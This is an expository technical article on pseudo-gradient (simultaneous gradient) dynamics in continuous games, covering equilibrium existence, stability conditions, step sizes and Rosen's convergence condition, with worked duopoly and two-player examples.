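# Pseudo-gradient dynamics: simultaneous gradient learning in games with continuous strategies

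## Continuous games, pure equilibria and what a pseudo-gradient is

Pseudo-gradient dynamics is a model of learning in games where each player chooses its strategy from a continuous range, such as a price, a quantity of output or the weights of a neural network. At each step, all players simultaneously adjust their strategies, each in the direction that would raise its own payoff fastest if nobody else moved. The pseudo-gradient is the vector formed by stacking these individual directions. Most of the theory is about whether and where this process settles, and in particular whether it reaches a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by moving alone.

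The idea comes from mathematical economics. Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz studied gradient adjustment by many players in *Stability of the Gradient Process in n-Person Games* (1960). Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, wrote the adjustment as a system of differential equations and proved that in one class of games it always converges to the only equilibrium. Much of the current interest comes from markets where software sets prices and bids. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Agentic Markets*, point out that these algorithms lack the information about rivals' costs and values needed to compute an equilibrium in advance, so they can reach one only by learning.

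### Continuous games and pure Nash equilibrium

A continuous game has a finite number of players. Player i picks a strategy xi from a set Xi, and its payoff ui(x) depends on the profile x = (x1, ..., xn) of all players' strategies. In *Learning in Games with Continuous Action Sets and Unknown Payoff Functions*, Mertikopoulos and Zhou (2016) make the usual assumptions that each Xi is compact (it is bounded and includes its boundary) and convex (the straight line between any two strategies in the set stays inside it), and that each payoff has a continuous derivative in the player's own strategy.

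A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's payoff given the others' strategies. A pure Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every strategy is a best response to the rest. "Pure" means that each player plays one definite strategy, whereas in a mixed equilibrium players draw their strategies at random from a distribution.

The standard illustration is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce. Suppose two firms make the same good at a cost of 3 per unit, each can make at most 6 units, and the market price is 12 − x1 − x2. Firm 1's profit is then

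u1 = x1(12 − x1 − x2) − 3x1 = 9x1 − x1² − x1x2,

and firm 2's is the same with the labels swapped. For any fixed x2, firm 1's profit is a downward parabola in x1 with its peak at (9 − x2)/2, so that is its best response. The two best-response lines cross once, at x1 = x2 = 3, where the price is 6 and each firm earns 9. Both would earn more (10.125) if both cut output to 2.25. But the best response to 2.25 is 3.375, so that arrangement comes apart as soon as either firm looks after itself. An equilibrium only has to withstand one player moving at a time, and it need not be good for anyone.

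A pure equilibrium exists if the strategy sets are nonempty, compact and convex and each player's payoff is continuous in the whole profile and quasiconcave in the player's own strategy. Quasiconcave means that as a player moves its strategy along a straight line, its payoff never falls and then rises again. Martin and Sandholm (2024), in *Joint-perturbation simultaneous pseudo-gradient*, credit this classical result to papers that Glicksberg, Fan and Debreu each published in 1952.

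Without the last condition, quasiconcavity, a game may have no pure equilibrium. Bichler and colleagues give an example in which both players pick a number between 0 and 1, player 1 receives sin(2π(x2 − x1)), and player 2 receives the negative of that. Each player's payoff can fall and then rise as that player's own number increases, so quasiconcavity fails. Each player can earn the maximum of 1 against any choice by the other, so both would have to earn 1 in a pure equilibrium. That is impossible because the payoffs sum to zero. The game has a mixed equilibrium in which each player draws its number uniformly at random.

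The proofs that an equilibrium exists rely on fixed-point theorems, which don't show how players could reach one. Mertikopoulos and Zhou ask whether players converge to equilibrium if they all use "no-regret" rules, which in the long run do about as well on average as the best single strategy in hindsight. Their answer for games in general is "a resounding 'no'", because such players may cycle even in simple finite games.

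### The pseudo-gradient and its Jacobian

Write vi(x) for the gradient of player i's payoff with respect to player i's own strategy. The pseudo-gradient is the stack

v(x) = (v1(x), ..., vn(x)).

For the two firms, v(x) = (9 − 2x1 − x2, 9 − x1 − 2x2). At the profile (1, 1) it equals (6, 6), so both firms want to expand. It is zero at (3, 3).

Each component of v is the derivative of one firm's own profit, so v differs from the gradient of total profit. The derivative of u1 + u2 with respect to x1 is 9 − 2x1 − 2x2, whereas v1 is 9 − 2x1 − x2. The extra −x2 is the profit firm 2 loses, per unit of firm 1's output, because that output lowers the price. Firm 1 has no reason to count this loss, so it doesn't appear in v1.

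v may still be the gradient of some other function, which we can test using the game Jacobian J(x), the matrix of derivatives of v. The entry in row i, column j is the rate at which player i's own-payoff slope changes as player j's strategy changes. If v is the gradient of a smooth function f, this entry is the second derivative of f in xi and xj. The entry in row j, column i is the same, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter for smooth functions, so J must be symmetric. Conversely, if J is symmetric everywhere on a convex set, then v is the gradient of some function f, and the game is a potential game with f as its potential.

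The duopoly passes because its J, with rows (−2, −1) and (−1, −2), is symmetric, and v is the gradient of f = 9x1 + 9x2 − x1² − x2² − x1x2. The two rival firms are therefore following the gradient of the same function without knowing it. This f exists only because both firms' outputs happen to lower the price at the same rate. Mertikopoulos and Zhou let each firm's output lower the price at its own rate. If the price is 12 − 2x1 − x2, the off-diagonal entries of J become −1 and −2, and no such f exists.

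Gradient ascent on a smooth function increases its value with every small enough step, so it can't cycle. Without f, this argument no longer applies. When J is asymmetric, v gives a net push around some closed loops, so players who keep following v can in principle return to where they started. Rodrigues, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lie-Bracket Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Bounded Update Rates for Noncooperative Games* that they use a pseudo-gradient because a true gradient needs one scalar function, and a game has a separate payoff for each player.

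### Equilibrium as an inequality

Let e be a pure Nash equilibrium. If player i starts to shift from ei towards some other allowed strategy xi, its payoff initially changes at the rate ⟨vi(e), xi − ei⟩, where the angle brackets denote the inner product. That rate can't be positive, or player i would gain by moving. Adding up over the players gives

⟨v(e), x − e⟩ ≤ 0 for every allowed profile x.

A condition of this form is a variational inequality. Geometrically, v(e) makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with every direction in which the profile could move. If e lies in the interior, the profile can move in every direction, including that of v(e), so v(e) must be zero. On the boundary, v(e) can be nonzero as long as it points outwards. For example, cutting both firms' capacity from 6 to 2 moves the equilibrium to (2, 2), where v = (3, 3). Both firms would like to produce more there but are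 already at capacity.

Going the other way, from the inequality back to equilibrium, takes concavity. Suppose e satisfies the inequality. Changing only player i's strategy shows that its payoff has no upward slope at ei in any allowed direction. If ui is concave in xi, its graph never rises above its tangent at ei, so a player that can't improve by a small step can't improve by a large one. In games that are concave in this sense, the solutions of the variational inequality are exactly the pure Nash equilibria. (Papers that minimise costs use F = −v and turn the inequality round, as Arefizadeh and Nedić (2025), in *Existence of Solutions for Non-monotone Variational Inequalities and Implications for Games*, do.)

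Without concavity, a solution of the inequality is only a profile at which no player can improve to first order by a small feasible move. Kosohorská, Kroupa and Votroubek (2026) call this a first-order Nash equilibrium in *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games*. Arefizadeh and Nedić prefer "quasi-Nash equilibrium", and others write "game-stationary" or "variational" equilibrium. One always exists if the strategy sets are compact and convex and the payoffs are continuously differentiable. The map that sends each profile x to the allowed profile nearest to x + v(x) is continuous and takes a compact convex set to itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. Its fixed points are exactly the solutions of the inequality.

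In the worst case, none of a game's first-order equilibria is a Nash equilibrium. Kosohorská and colleagues mention the game in which both players choose from [0, 1], player 1 receives (x1 − x2)² and player 2 receives −(x1 − x2)². Player 1 wants to be far from player 2, and player 2 wants to be close to player 1. The pseudo-gradient is v = (2(x1 − x2), 2(x1 − x2)), which vanishes whenever x1 = x2, and checking the edges gives no other solutions. The first-order equilibria are therefore the profiles with x1 = x2. At each of them player 1's payoff is at its minimum, so any move by player 1 would raise it. The game therefore has no pure Nash equilibrium, not even a local one, in which players only consider nearby alternatives.

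Arefizadeh and Nedić motivate the weaker concepts by bounded rationality, arguing that players who can't search all their options tend to settle for something locally better. This argument is reasonable when the profile is at least a local maximum for each player. It is weak for the chasing game, where player 1 would discover a way to improve after even the slightest accidental nudge. Second-order conditions normally distinguish the two cases. Arefizadeh and Nedić also prove that a quasi-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium under a Polyak–Łojasiewicz-type condition, which roughly rules out flat spots in a player's payoff except at that player's best responses.

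### A two-player example

Most of what can happen under gradient play already happens in a game with two players, one number each, and payoffs

u1 = −x1²/2 + a·x1·x2

u2 = −x2²/2 + b·x1·x2.

The squared terms pull each player towards zero. The constant a sets how strongly player 2's position affects what player 1 wants, and b does the same for player 2. Differentiating each payoff in the player's own strategy gives

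v(x) = (−x1 + a·x2, b·x1 − x2),

and J is the same matrix everywhere, with rows (−1, a) and (b, −1).

Strategies here can be any real numbers, so the strategy sets aren't compact and the existence theorem doesn't apply, but we can find the equilibria directly. Player 1's best response is a·x2 and player 2's is b·x1. These two lines meet only at the origin unless ab = 1, in which case they coincide and every point on them is an equilibrium. Each player's payoff is concave in their own strategy, so the origin is a Nash equilibrium for every a and b, regardless of how the learning dynamics behave near it.

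Rodrigues and colleagues treat the general version with any number of players and quadratic payoffs, so that v(x) = Hx + h for a constant matrix H and vector h. They note that quadratic payoffs are a useful second-order approximation to more complicated ones. Near an interior equilibrium e of a smooth game, v(x) is approximately J(e)(x − e), so the linear case is a guide to local behaviour in other smooth games.

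Four settings of a and b are worth having names for:

| Setting | a | b | What the players want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild attraction | 1/2 | 1/2 | Each wants to go half as far from zero as the other, on the same side |
| Strong attraction | 2 | 2 | Each wants to go twice as far as the other, on the same side |
| Balanced chase | −2 | 2 | Player 2 follows player 1; player 1 wants the opposite side from player 2 |
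| Lopsided chase | −4 | 1 | The same chase, with player 1 reacting four times as strongly as player 2 |

In the two attraction settings, J is symmetric and f = −x1²/2 − x2²/2 + a·x1·x2 is a potential. In the chases, J isn't symmetric, and the loop test measures the asymmetry. The line integral of v once anticlockwise around a circle of radius 1 is π(b − a), which is 4π in the balanced chase and 5π in the lopsided one.

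The symmetry of J depends partly on the units of the payoffs. If a and b differ but have the same sign, multiplying u1 by b/a makes J symmetric without changing either player's best response, though it changes how fast player 1 moves. If the signs are opposite, as in the chases, no positive rescaling makes J symmetric, so the dynamics differ from hill-climbing whatever the units. The lopsided chase is close to what Bichler and colleagues call the Spiral Game, which has the same cross terms and half the curvature in player 2's payoff.

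Dropping the squared terms and setting a = −1 and b = 1 gives a fifth case, the bilinear zero-sum game u1 = −x1x2 and u2 = x1x2, with v(x) = (−x2, x1). At every point, v is perpendicular to the line back to the equilibrium, so it has no component towards the equilibrium.

### Other uses of the word

In control theory, and in the work that descends from Rosen, "pseudo-gradient" means v(x). Rosen's own version allows a positive weight on each player's gradient. Researchers who work with evolution strategies, a family of methods that optimise by trying out random changes to the parameters, use the same word for a different object. Martin and Sandholm start from any function f, which may have jumps, and average it over random perturbations:

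fσ(x) = the mean of f(x + σz), with z drawn from a standard normal distribution.

Their pseudo-gradient is the gradient of fσ, and their name for v is the "simultaneous gradient".

Auctions show why the smoothed version is useful. Suppose a bidder values an item at 15, the highest rival bid is 10, and the winner pays its own bid. The bidder's payoff is 0 below 10 and 15 minus the bid above it. At a bid of 9 the slope is zero, so a learner following the ordinary gradient would not raise its bid, even though bidding a little over 10 would gain nearly 5. Smoothing with σ = 1 spreads the jump out, and the slope at 9 becomes roughly +1. A learner can also estimate the smoothed slope from payoff values alone, which is useful when the payoff function is a black box.

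The two meanings combine when each player smooths its own payoff and the gradients of the smoothed payoffs are stacked into one vector. Martin and Sandholm call this vector the "simultaneous pseudo-gradient". It is the v of a slightly different game, one with smoothed payoffs, whose equilibria can differ from those of the original. An older usage comes from the optimisation of a single function. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) explains that in *Pseudogradient adaptation and training algorithms* (Tsypkin and Polyak, 1973), a pseudo-gradient is a random direction that on average makes an acute angle with the true gradient.

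The term "smoothed pseudo-gradient" is best kept for the averaged object, and "pseudo-gradient" for v(x). The two are equal in the two-player example, because averaging −x1²/2 + a·x1·x2 over normal noise in x1 only subtracts the constant σ²/2, which doesn't affect the gradient.

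## The update rule when all players move at once

Suppose the players have just played the profile x. In gradient play they all move at once, and player i's next strategy is

xi + γ·vi(x),

where γ is a small positive number called the step size or learning rate. If this lands outside Xi, the player moves to the nearest allowed strategy instead.

### One round of play

To compute vi(x), a player needs to know its own payoff function and the others' current strategies, but not the others' payoff functions or how they choose their steps. Game theorists call learning rules with this restriction uncoupled. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) points out that the restriction more or less forces players to be selfish, since a player who doesn't know the others' payoffs can't deliberately help or harm them.

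A player can sometimes work out its slope without seeing the other players' actions. In the duopoly, firm 1's slope is 9 − 2x1 − x2, which equals the market price minus 3 minus x1. A firm that knows its own cost and its own effect on the price can therefore calculate its slope from the price and its own output. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, also allow for players who have only a noisy estimate of their gradient that is right on average. Players who see only their payoffs have to construct such an estimate themselves.

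In the two-player example with a = −3 and b = 3, a stronger version of the balanced chase, v(x) = (−x1 − 3x2, 3x1 − x2). Suppose the players are at (1, 1) and γ = 0.1. Player 1 treats x2 = 1 as fixed and finds a slope of −4. Player 2 treats x1 = 1 as fixed and finds a slope of 2. They move to (0.6, 1.2).

In this round, player 2's payoff falls from 2.5 to 1.44, even though player 2 moved in the direction of its own gradient. The payoff would have risen to 2.88 if player 1 had stayed put. Each player's gradient is correct only if nobody else moves. Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) give this as a main reason why convergence results for optimising a single function don't carry over to games, in *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates*.

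### Projection onto the strategy set

Projection replaces a point with the nearest allowed one. Each player has its own strategy set, so each can project independently. If a strategy is a number in an interval, projection moves any number outside the interval to the nearest endpoint.

For example, suppose each duopolist has a capacity of 2 and starts at 1, with γ = 0.1. Both slopes are 6, so both firms expand to 1.6. The slopes there are 4.2, which would take the firms to 2.02, but projection brings them back to 2. From then on the slopes are 3, so in every round the gradient step would take each firm to 2.3 and projection returns it to 2, the boundary equilibrium.

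In continuous time, projection acts on the direction of movement. Gadjov and Pavel (2017), in *A Passivity-Based Approach to Nash Equilibrium Seeking over Networks*, split v at a boundary point into a part that points straight out of the set and a part the player can follow, and keep only the second part. Suppose a player can divide up to one unit of effort between two activities and is using the whole unit. If its gradient is (1, 0), meaning that only more of the first activity would help, the outward part is (1/2, 1/2). Removing it leaves (1/2, −1/2), so the player shifts effort from the second activity to the first.

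### From steps to a differential equation

If we count each round as an amount γ of time and let γ shrink to zero, the path of play approaches a solution of dx/dt = v(x). Without projection, the discrete rule is Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme for solving that equation. Theorists usually study the equation first because the theory of dynamical systems applies to it directly. Mazumdar and colleagues note that if solutions starting near an equilibrium converge to it exponentially fast, the discrete rule does too, provided the step is small enough for the particular game.

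In the example with a = −3 and b = 3, the rate of change of half the squared distance from the origin is

x1(−x1 − 3x2) + x2(3x1 − x2) = −x1² − x2².

The cross terms cancel, so the distance to the origin shrinks as e^(−t) from every starting point. As the players' joint strategy spirals in, it circles the origin at 3 radians per unit of time.

With finite steps, they may not. At distance r from the origin, v(x) consists of a part of length r that points at the origin and a part of length 3r at right angles to it. A step of size γ therefore takes the players γr inwards and 3γr sideways. By Pythagoras, the new distance is r times

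√((1 − γ)² + (3γ)²) = √(1 − 2γ + 10γ²).

This is below 1 only if γ is below 2/(1 + 9) = 0.2.

| Step size γ | Factor per round | Distance after 20 rounds, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | √0.9 ≈ 0.949 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | √1.3 ≈ 1.140 | 13.8 |

At γ = 0.2 the players stay on a circle, and at 0.3 they spiral outwards. Restricting both strategies to [−1, 1] would stop them from diverging to infinity at 0.3, but they would still never settle at the origin, because the update moves them away from it whenever they are close. When both players use the same step size, 0.1 gives the fastest convergence, but it still takes 88 rounds to cut their distance from the origin to 1% of its initial value.

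The trouble is that v turns as the players move, while a step is straight. A solution of the equation curves around the origin, and a step leaves the curve along its tangent, which lies outside it. The faster the turning relative to the pull inwards, the shorter the steps have to be. Chasnov and colleagues give the exact local test in terms of the eigenvalues of J at the equilibrium. When translated to payoffs, a pair of eigenvalues −p ± qi, where p is the rate of approach and q the rate of turning, limits the step to 2p/(p² + q²). Here p = 1 and q = 3. Both the balanced and the lopsided chase have q = 2, so their limit is 0.4. In a potential game q is zero, and only the curvature limits the step. (In strongly monotone games, where for some μ > 0 the inner product of v(x′) − v(x) with x′ − x is at most −μ times the squared distance between x and x′, a simpler bound uses only μ and how fast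 v can change.)

Another way to account for finite steps is to look for a different equation that they follow more closely. *Backward error analysis*, the technique for finding one, is the basis of *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games* (2021) and of the longer treatment in *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023). For simultaneous steps of the same size, the corrected equation is

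dx/dt = v(x) − (γ/2)·J(x)·v(x).

Over one round, play departs from the original equation by order γ² and from the corrected one by order γ³. In the example, the correction lowers the rate of approach from 1 to 1 − 4γ. At γ = 0.1, the original equation predicts that each round multiplies the remaining distance by 0.905. The corrected one predicts 0.942, and the true value is 0.949. The corrected equation also predicts that divergence starts at γ = 0.25, but it actually starts at 0.2. The correction is different if the players take turns.

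When the gradients are noisy, a constant step also keeps the strategies jittering around the equilibrium. The usual remedy is to shrink the steps slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, as with a step of 1/k in round k. In the example, the first four steps are too large and push the players about six times further from the equilibrium, but from the sixth round on every step is below 0.2 and the distance falls.

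### Simultaneous best response

Instead of taking small steps, players could also jump straight to their best responses. In the two-player example, this sends (x1, x2) to (a·x2, b·x1). Two such rounds multiply each player's strategy by ab, so play converges only if |ab| is below 1. With a = −3 and b = 3, ab is −9, and the players go from (1, 0) to (0, 3), then (−9, 0), then (0, −27).

Simultaneous best response is gradient play with a step of 1. Player 1's slope is −x1 + a·x2, and adding all of that to x1 gives a·x2. The formula for the factor per round agrees, giving √9 = 3 at γ = 1. Parise and Ozdaglar (2017), in *A variational inequality framework for network games*, show that the same holds for a broader class of games with payoffs quadratic in own strategy, if gradient play uses projection and scales each player's step by that player's own curvature. They also consider players who move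 continuously towards their best responses. In the two-player example, that process has the same equation as gradient play, dx/dt = v(x), so it converges for a = −3 and b = 3. Simultaneous best response moves in the same directions but diverges because its steps are too large.

Parise and Ozdaglar's counterexample shows that this can happen without rotation. Four players each choose an effort of at least zero, and each one's best response is 1 minus half the total effort of the other three, or zero if that is negative. At equilibrium, everyone chooses 0.4. If all four start at 0, they all jump to 1. The others' total is then 3, so everyone drops back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. This is a potential game, but simultaneous best responses can lower the potential because each player ignores the same adjustment being made by the other three. Gradient play with γ = 0.1 converges from the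 same start, closing a quarter of the remaining gap to 0.4 in each round.

Best response works well when the players influence each other only weakly. With a = −1/2 and b = 1/2, it halves the distance to the equilibrium every round, while gradient play with γ = 0.1 removes only about 10%. But best response requires each player to solve an optimisation problem every round, which is difficult if a strategy consists of the weights of a neural network.

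### Players who learn at different speeds

Nothing forces the players to agree on a step size. With separate rates γ1 and γ2, both no larger than 2, play in the running example converges exactly when

1/γ1 + 1/γ2 > 10.

If the two rates are equal, the limit is again 0.2. If player 1 uses a rate of 0.3, play still converges if player 2 keeps its rate below 0.15.

Unequal rates can also make convergence much faster. With γ1 = 1 and γ2 = 0.04, the distance shrinks in the long run by an average factor of 0.6 per round, compared with 0.949 for the best common step. Player 1 jumps to its best response, −3x2, in every round. The slow player's slope, 3x1 − x2, is then close to −10x2, which pushes x2 strongly toward zero, and most of the circling disappears. Chasnov and colleagues prove a general version of this for step sizes that shrink over time. If one player's steps become negligible compared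 with the other's, the fast player ends up tracking its best response to the slow one, provided it would reach that response if the slow player stood still.

A player's speed can affect where play ends up as well as how soon it gets there. When a game has several equilibria, unequal rates bend the paths, which changes which starting points lead to which equilibrium. Chasnov and colleagues suggest that this tends to favour the slower player, but they support this with numerical examples, not a theorem. In the running example the only equilibrium is the origin, so neither player can gain a lasting advantage by being slow.

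Learning rates can also decide whether an equilibrium is stable, meaning that play returns to it after a small disturbance. Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, find that this can't happen when two players each choose one number and both payoffs curve downwards at a Nash equilibrium. If such an equilibrium is stable at one ratio of rates, it is stable at all of them. This is because stability in two dimensions requires J to have a negative trace and a positive determinant. Multiplying each row by a positive rate keeps both diagonal entries negative, so the trace stays negative, and it doesn't change the sign of the determinant.

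With three players the guarantee fails. Consider

u1 = −x1²/2 + (3/2)·x1·x2 − x1·x3

u2 = −x2²/2 + (3/2)·x1·x2 − x2·x3

u3 = −x3²/2 + x3·(x1 + x2).

The origin is the only Nash equilibrium. Without player 3, players 1 and 2 would drive each other away from it. Player 3 follows their sum, which pushes both of them back. If all three learn at the same rate in continuous time, this push is enough to make the origin stable. If player 3 learns at less than half the others' rate, it reacts too late and play spirals away, even though the payoffs and the equilibrium are the same.

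In a companion paper with the same main title, Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020) study two players whose strategies have several components. They prove that in zero-sum games an equilibrium where each player's payoff curves strictly downwards in its own strategy is stable at every ratio of rates. In a potential game J is symmetric, and rescaling its rows by positive rates doesn't change how many of its eigenvalues are positive, so an equilibrium is either stable at every ratio or unstable at every ratio. Their statement that equilibria of potential games are not robust to learning rates in general is therefore easy to misread. Their numerical example, a zero-sum game dominated by rotation, converged fastest when player 2's rate was about 28 times player 1's. They held player 1's rate fixed at 0.001, so part of the speed-up came from player 2 taking bigger steps.

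### Players who cannot see each other

So far each player has seen the strategies that enter its gradient. In a large communication or power network, a player may hear only from a few neighbours. Gadjov and Pavel deal with this by having each player keep an estimate of everyone else's strategy and exchange estimates with its neighbours. Two things then happen at once:

- Each player changes its own strategy along vi, computed from its estimates. It also moves its strategy towards what its neighbours believe it to be.
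- Each player moves its estimates of the others towards its neighbours' values.

A player knows its own strategy, but Gadjov and Pavel still need the pull on it to prove that estimates and strategies can settle together without the estimates having to update faster. The process can come to rest only at a Nash equilibrium that every player estimates correctly. This is because the exchanges between neighbours cancel when we add up the adjustments over all players, so every vi must be zero at a point of rest. The disagreements between neighbours must then be zero too.

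Whether play gets there depends on the network. For strongly monotone games, Gadjov and Pavel prove convergence if

λ2 > θ²/μ + θ.

Here θ bounds how fast the players' gradients can change as strategies and estimates change, and μ is the strength of the pull from the definition of strong monotonicity. The algebraic connectivity, λ2, is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix, and it measures how quickly disagreement dies out when neighbours average their values. It is 10 for ten players who are all linked to each other and 0.38 for ten players in a ring. Roughly, the condition requires information to spread faster than errors in the players' estimates can lead to wrong moves.

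The running example with a = −3 and b = 3 has μ = 1 and θ = √10, so the condition requires λ2 above 13.2. Two players joined by a single link of weight w have λ2 = 2w, so the condition requires a weight above 6.6. It is sufficient but not necessary, and computing the eigenvalues shows that any weight above 1 is enough here. At a weight of exactly 1 the players circle forever, and at 1/2 they spiral outwards, even though this game always converges in continuous time when they can see each other. This happens because each player is reacting to where the other used to be. Weights below 1/4 also give convergence, because the estimates then change so slowly that each player has time to settle near its best response to them.

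Players may not know λ2, because it depends on the whole network. In *Distributed averaging integral Nash equilibrium seeking on networks*, De Persis and Grammatico (2018) remove the need to know it by letting each player strengthen its own coupling for as long as it disagrees with its neighbours. They prove convergence over any connected network with two-way links, under similar assumptions about the game. This requires players to send each other their coupling strengths and current disagreements as well as their estimates.

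The opposite approach is to have the players change their strategies more slowly. Huang (2024), in *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking for a Class of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, considers a network whose links come and go, so that it may be disconnected at every moment. Play in a strongly monotone game still converges if the links that appear within each time window of some bounded length together give every player a route to every other, and if the players change their strategies slowly enough for the estimates to keep up.

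## Conditions that guarantee convergence to a pure Nash equilibrium

In the running example with a = −3 and b = 3, the players' influences on each other cancel, and in continuous time their distance from the equilibrium shrinks at every moment. Most convergence theorems generalise this observation to a class of games in which gradient play always reduces some measure of distance to equilibrium, or always increases some other quantity.

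### Rosen's condition

Rosen gives each player i a positive weight ri and requires that, for any two different profiles x and x′,

r1⟨v1(x′) − v1(x), x1′ − x1⟩ + ... + rn⟨vn(x′) − vn(x), xn′ − xn⟩ < 0.

He called this diagonal strict concavity. If x and x′ differ only in player i's strategy, the condition reduces to strict concavity of player i's payoff in its own strategy. If several players' strategies differ, the sum also includes the players' effects on each other's slopes, and the players' effects on their own slopes must outweigh these. When all the weights are 1, the condition is the same as strict monotonicity.

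Rosen also gave a test based on derivatives. Let R be the diagonal matrix of the players' weights. The condition holds if the symmetric matrix RJ(x) + J(x)ᵀR is negative definite at every profile x, meaning that zᵀ(RJ(x) + J(x)ᵀR)z < 0 for every nonzero vector z.

A game that meets the condition has at most one Nash equilibrium. Rosen assumed bounded strategy sets, but *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium* (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016) points out that his uniqueness proof also works for unbounded sets if an equilibrium exists.

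Convergence takes only a few lines to prove. Let e be the equilibrium, and let D be half the weighted squared distance to it:

D = ½(r1‖x1 − e1‖² + ... + rn‖xn − en‖²).

When the players follow dx/dt = v(x), D changes at the rate

Σ ri⟨vi(x), xi − ei⟩ = Σ ri⟨vi(x) − vi(e), xi − ei⟩ + Σ ri⟨vi(e), xi − ei⟩.

Rosen's condition makes the first sum on the right negative whenever x differs from e. The second sum can't be positive, because no player can gain to first order by moving away from an equilibrium. So D falls everywhere except at e. Since v is continuous and play stays in a bounded region, D can't converge to a positive value, so play converges to e from every starting point. Projection doesn't change this, because it removes only the outward part of v, which never brings a player closer to e.

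The same proof works when players learn at different fixed speeds. If player i moves at si times the normal speed, dividing its weight in D by si cancels the change. Rosen's condition therefore guarantees convergence in continuous time at every ratio of learning rates. The three-player game in the previous section loses stability when player 3 learns slowly, so no weights can make it satisfy the condition. It still converges when all players learn at the same rate, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

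Rosen's framework also covers players who share a constraint, such as a limit on their total use of a network. These games tend to have many equilibria. If two players with payoffs log x1 and log x2 divide one unit of a good, every division that uses the whole unit is an equilibrium, because neither player can take more. Altman and colleagues describe how Rosen narrowed these down to "normalised" equilibria, where each player's gain from slightly loosening the constraint is inversely proportional to that player's weight. In this example, weights r1 and r2 select the division in the ratio r1 : r2. Players can't project onto a shared constraint independently, so what follows assumes that each has its own strategy set.

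### What the weights do

In the running example, let d = x′ − x. With equal weights, the left-hand side of Rosen's condition is

−d1² − d2² + (a + b)d1d2,

which is negative for every nonzero d exactly when |a + b| < 2. With a weight of 1 on player 1 and r on player 2, it becomes

−d1² − r·d2² + (a + rb)d1d2,

which is negative for every nonzero d exactly when (a + rb)² < 4r.

If a and b have opposite signs, r = −a/b removes the cross term, so a suitable weight always exists. If they have the same sign, the best choice is r = a/b, which reduces the requirement to ab < 1. If one of them is zero, a sufficiently large or small r works. So some choice of weights meets the requirement exactly when ab < 1. The eigenvalues of J are −1 ± √(ab), so continuous-time gradient play also converges to the origin from every start exactly when ab < 1.

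If a = 4 and b = 0.1, their sum is 4.1, so the game fails the unweighted test. From (1, 1), the players' distance from the origin rises from 1.4 to about 2.1 before it starts to fall. But ab = 0.4, so the game passes the test with suitable weights. With r = 40, the expression is −d1² − 40d2² + 8d1d2, which is negative unless d1 = d2 = 0, because 8² is less than 4 · 40. At (1, 1), v = (3, −0.9), so player 1 moves away from the origin and player 2 moves toward it. Player 2's movement is weighted by 40, so D changes at the rate 3 − 36 = −33.

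We can also see this by changing units. If we measure player 2's strategy in units √40 times smaller, the cross effects 4 and 0.1 both become √0.4 ≈ 0.63, and the game is a mild attraction. The detour in the original units came from player 1 reacting strongly to small movements by player 2.

The weights also matter in Cournot competition. Suppose each firm has a constant unit cost and the price is A − b1x1 − ... − bnxn. Mertikopoulos and Zhou apply the unweighted test to this market. With two firms, it fails when one firm's output affects the price more than about 14 times as strongly as the other's. They report that 65% to 75% of markets with randomly drawn price effects pass, for anything from 2 to 100 firms. Their formula actually gives about 93% for two firms and almost none for 100. But the failures disappear once we use bi as firm i's weight, because Rosen's sum is then

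−(b1d1 + ... + bndn)² − (b1²d1² + ... + bn²dn²),

which is negative for every nonzero d. Every market of this form therefore has a single equilibrium, and gradient play converges to it in continuous time.

### Strong monotonicity

Rosen's condition says nothing about speed, or about how large a step the players can take. For that we need strong monotonicity, where the inner product of v(x′) − v(x) with x′ − x is at most −μ‖x′ − x‖². Suppose also that v is L-Lipschitz, meaning that ‖v(x′) − v(x)‖ is at most L‖x′ − x‖. If the equilibrium e is in the interior, v(e) = 0, and after one step of size γ the squared distance to e is

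‖x − e‖² + 2γ⟨v(x), x − e⟩ + γ²‖v(x)‖² ≤ (1 − 2γμ + γ²L²)‖x − e‖².

When γ < 2μ/L², the factor in brackets is below 1 and the distance shrinks geometrically. The bound is lowest at γ = μ/L², where each round multiplies the distance by at most √(1 − μ²/L²). The same bounds hold for an equilibrium on the boundary, because projection never increases the distance between two points.

For a = −3 and b = 3, μ is 1 and L is √10, so the formula gives a step-size limit of 0.2, which matches our direct calculation. For mild attraction, where a = b = 1/2, μ is 1/2 and L is 3/2. The formula then gives a limit of 0.44, but play converges for steps up to 1.33. The formula's limit is lower because it must also hold for games with rotation, which this game lacks.

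Noisy gradients slow convergence. Chandak, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy-Tailed and Long-Range Dependent Noise in Stochastic Approximation*, start from the standard case, where the errors average to zero given the past and have bounded variance. With step size c/k, the expected squared distance to equilibrium after k rounds is of order 1/k, provided c is large enough relative to 1/μ. If c is too small, the effect of the starting point fades too slowly, so choosing c requires a rough estimate of μ.

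They then consider two kinds of noise that this result doesn't cover:

- Heavy-tailed noise has occasional errors so large that its variance is infinite. They assume independent errors with a finite p-th moment for some p between 1 and 2, and prove that the expected distance is at most of order k^(−(p−1)/p).
- Long-range dependent noise has correlations that fade very slowly. If the correlation between errors h rounds apart falls like h^(−δ), with δ between 0 and 1, the expected squared distance is at most of order k^(−δ).

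Halving the bound on the distance takes 4 times as many rounds with ordinary noise, 8 times as many with p = 1.5, and 32 times as many with δ = 0.4. These are upper bounds, so play may converge faster.

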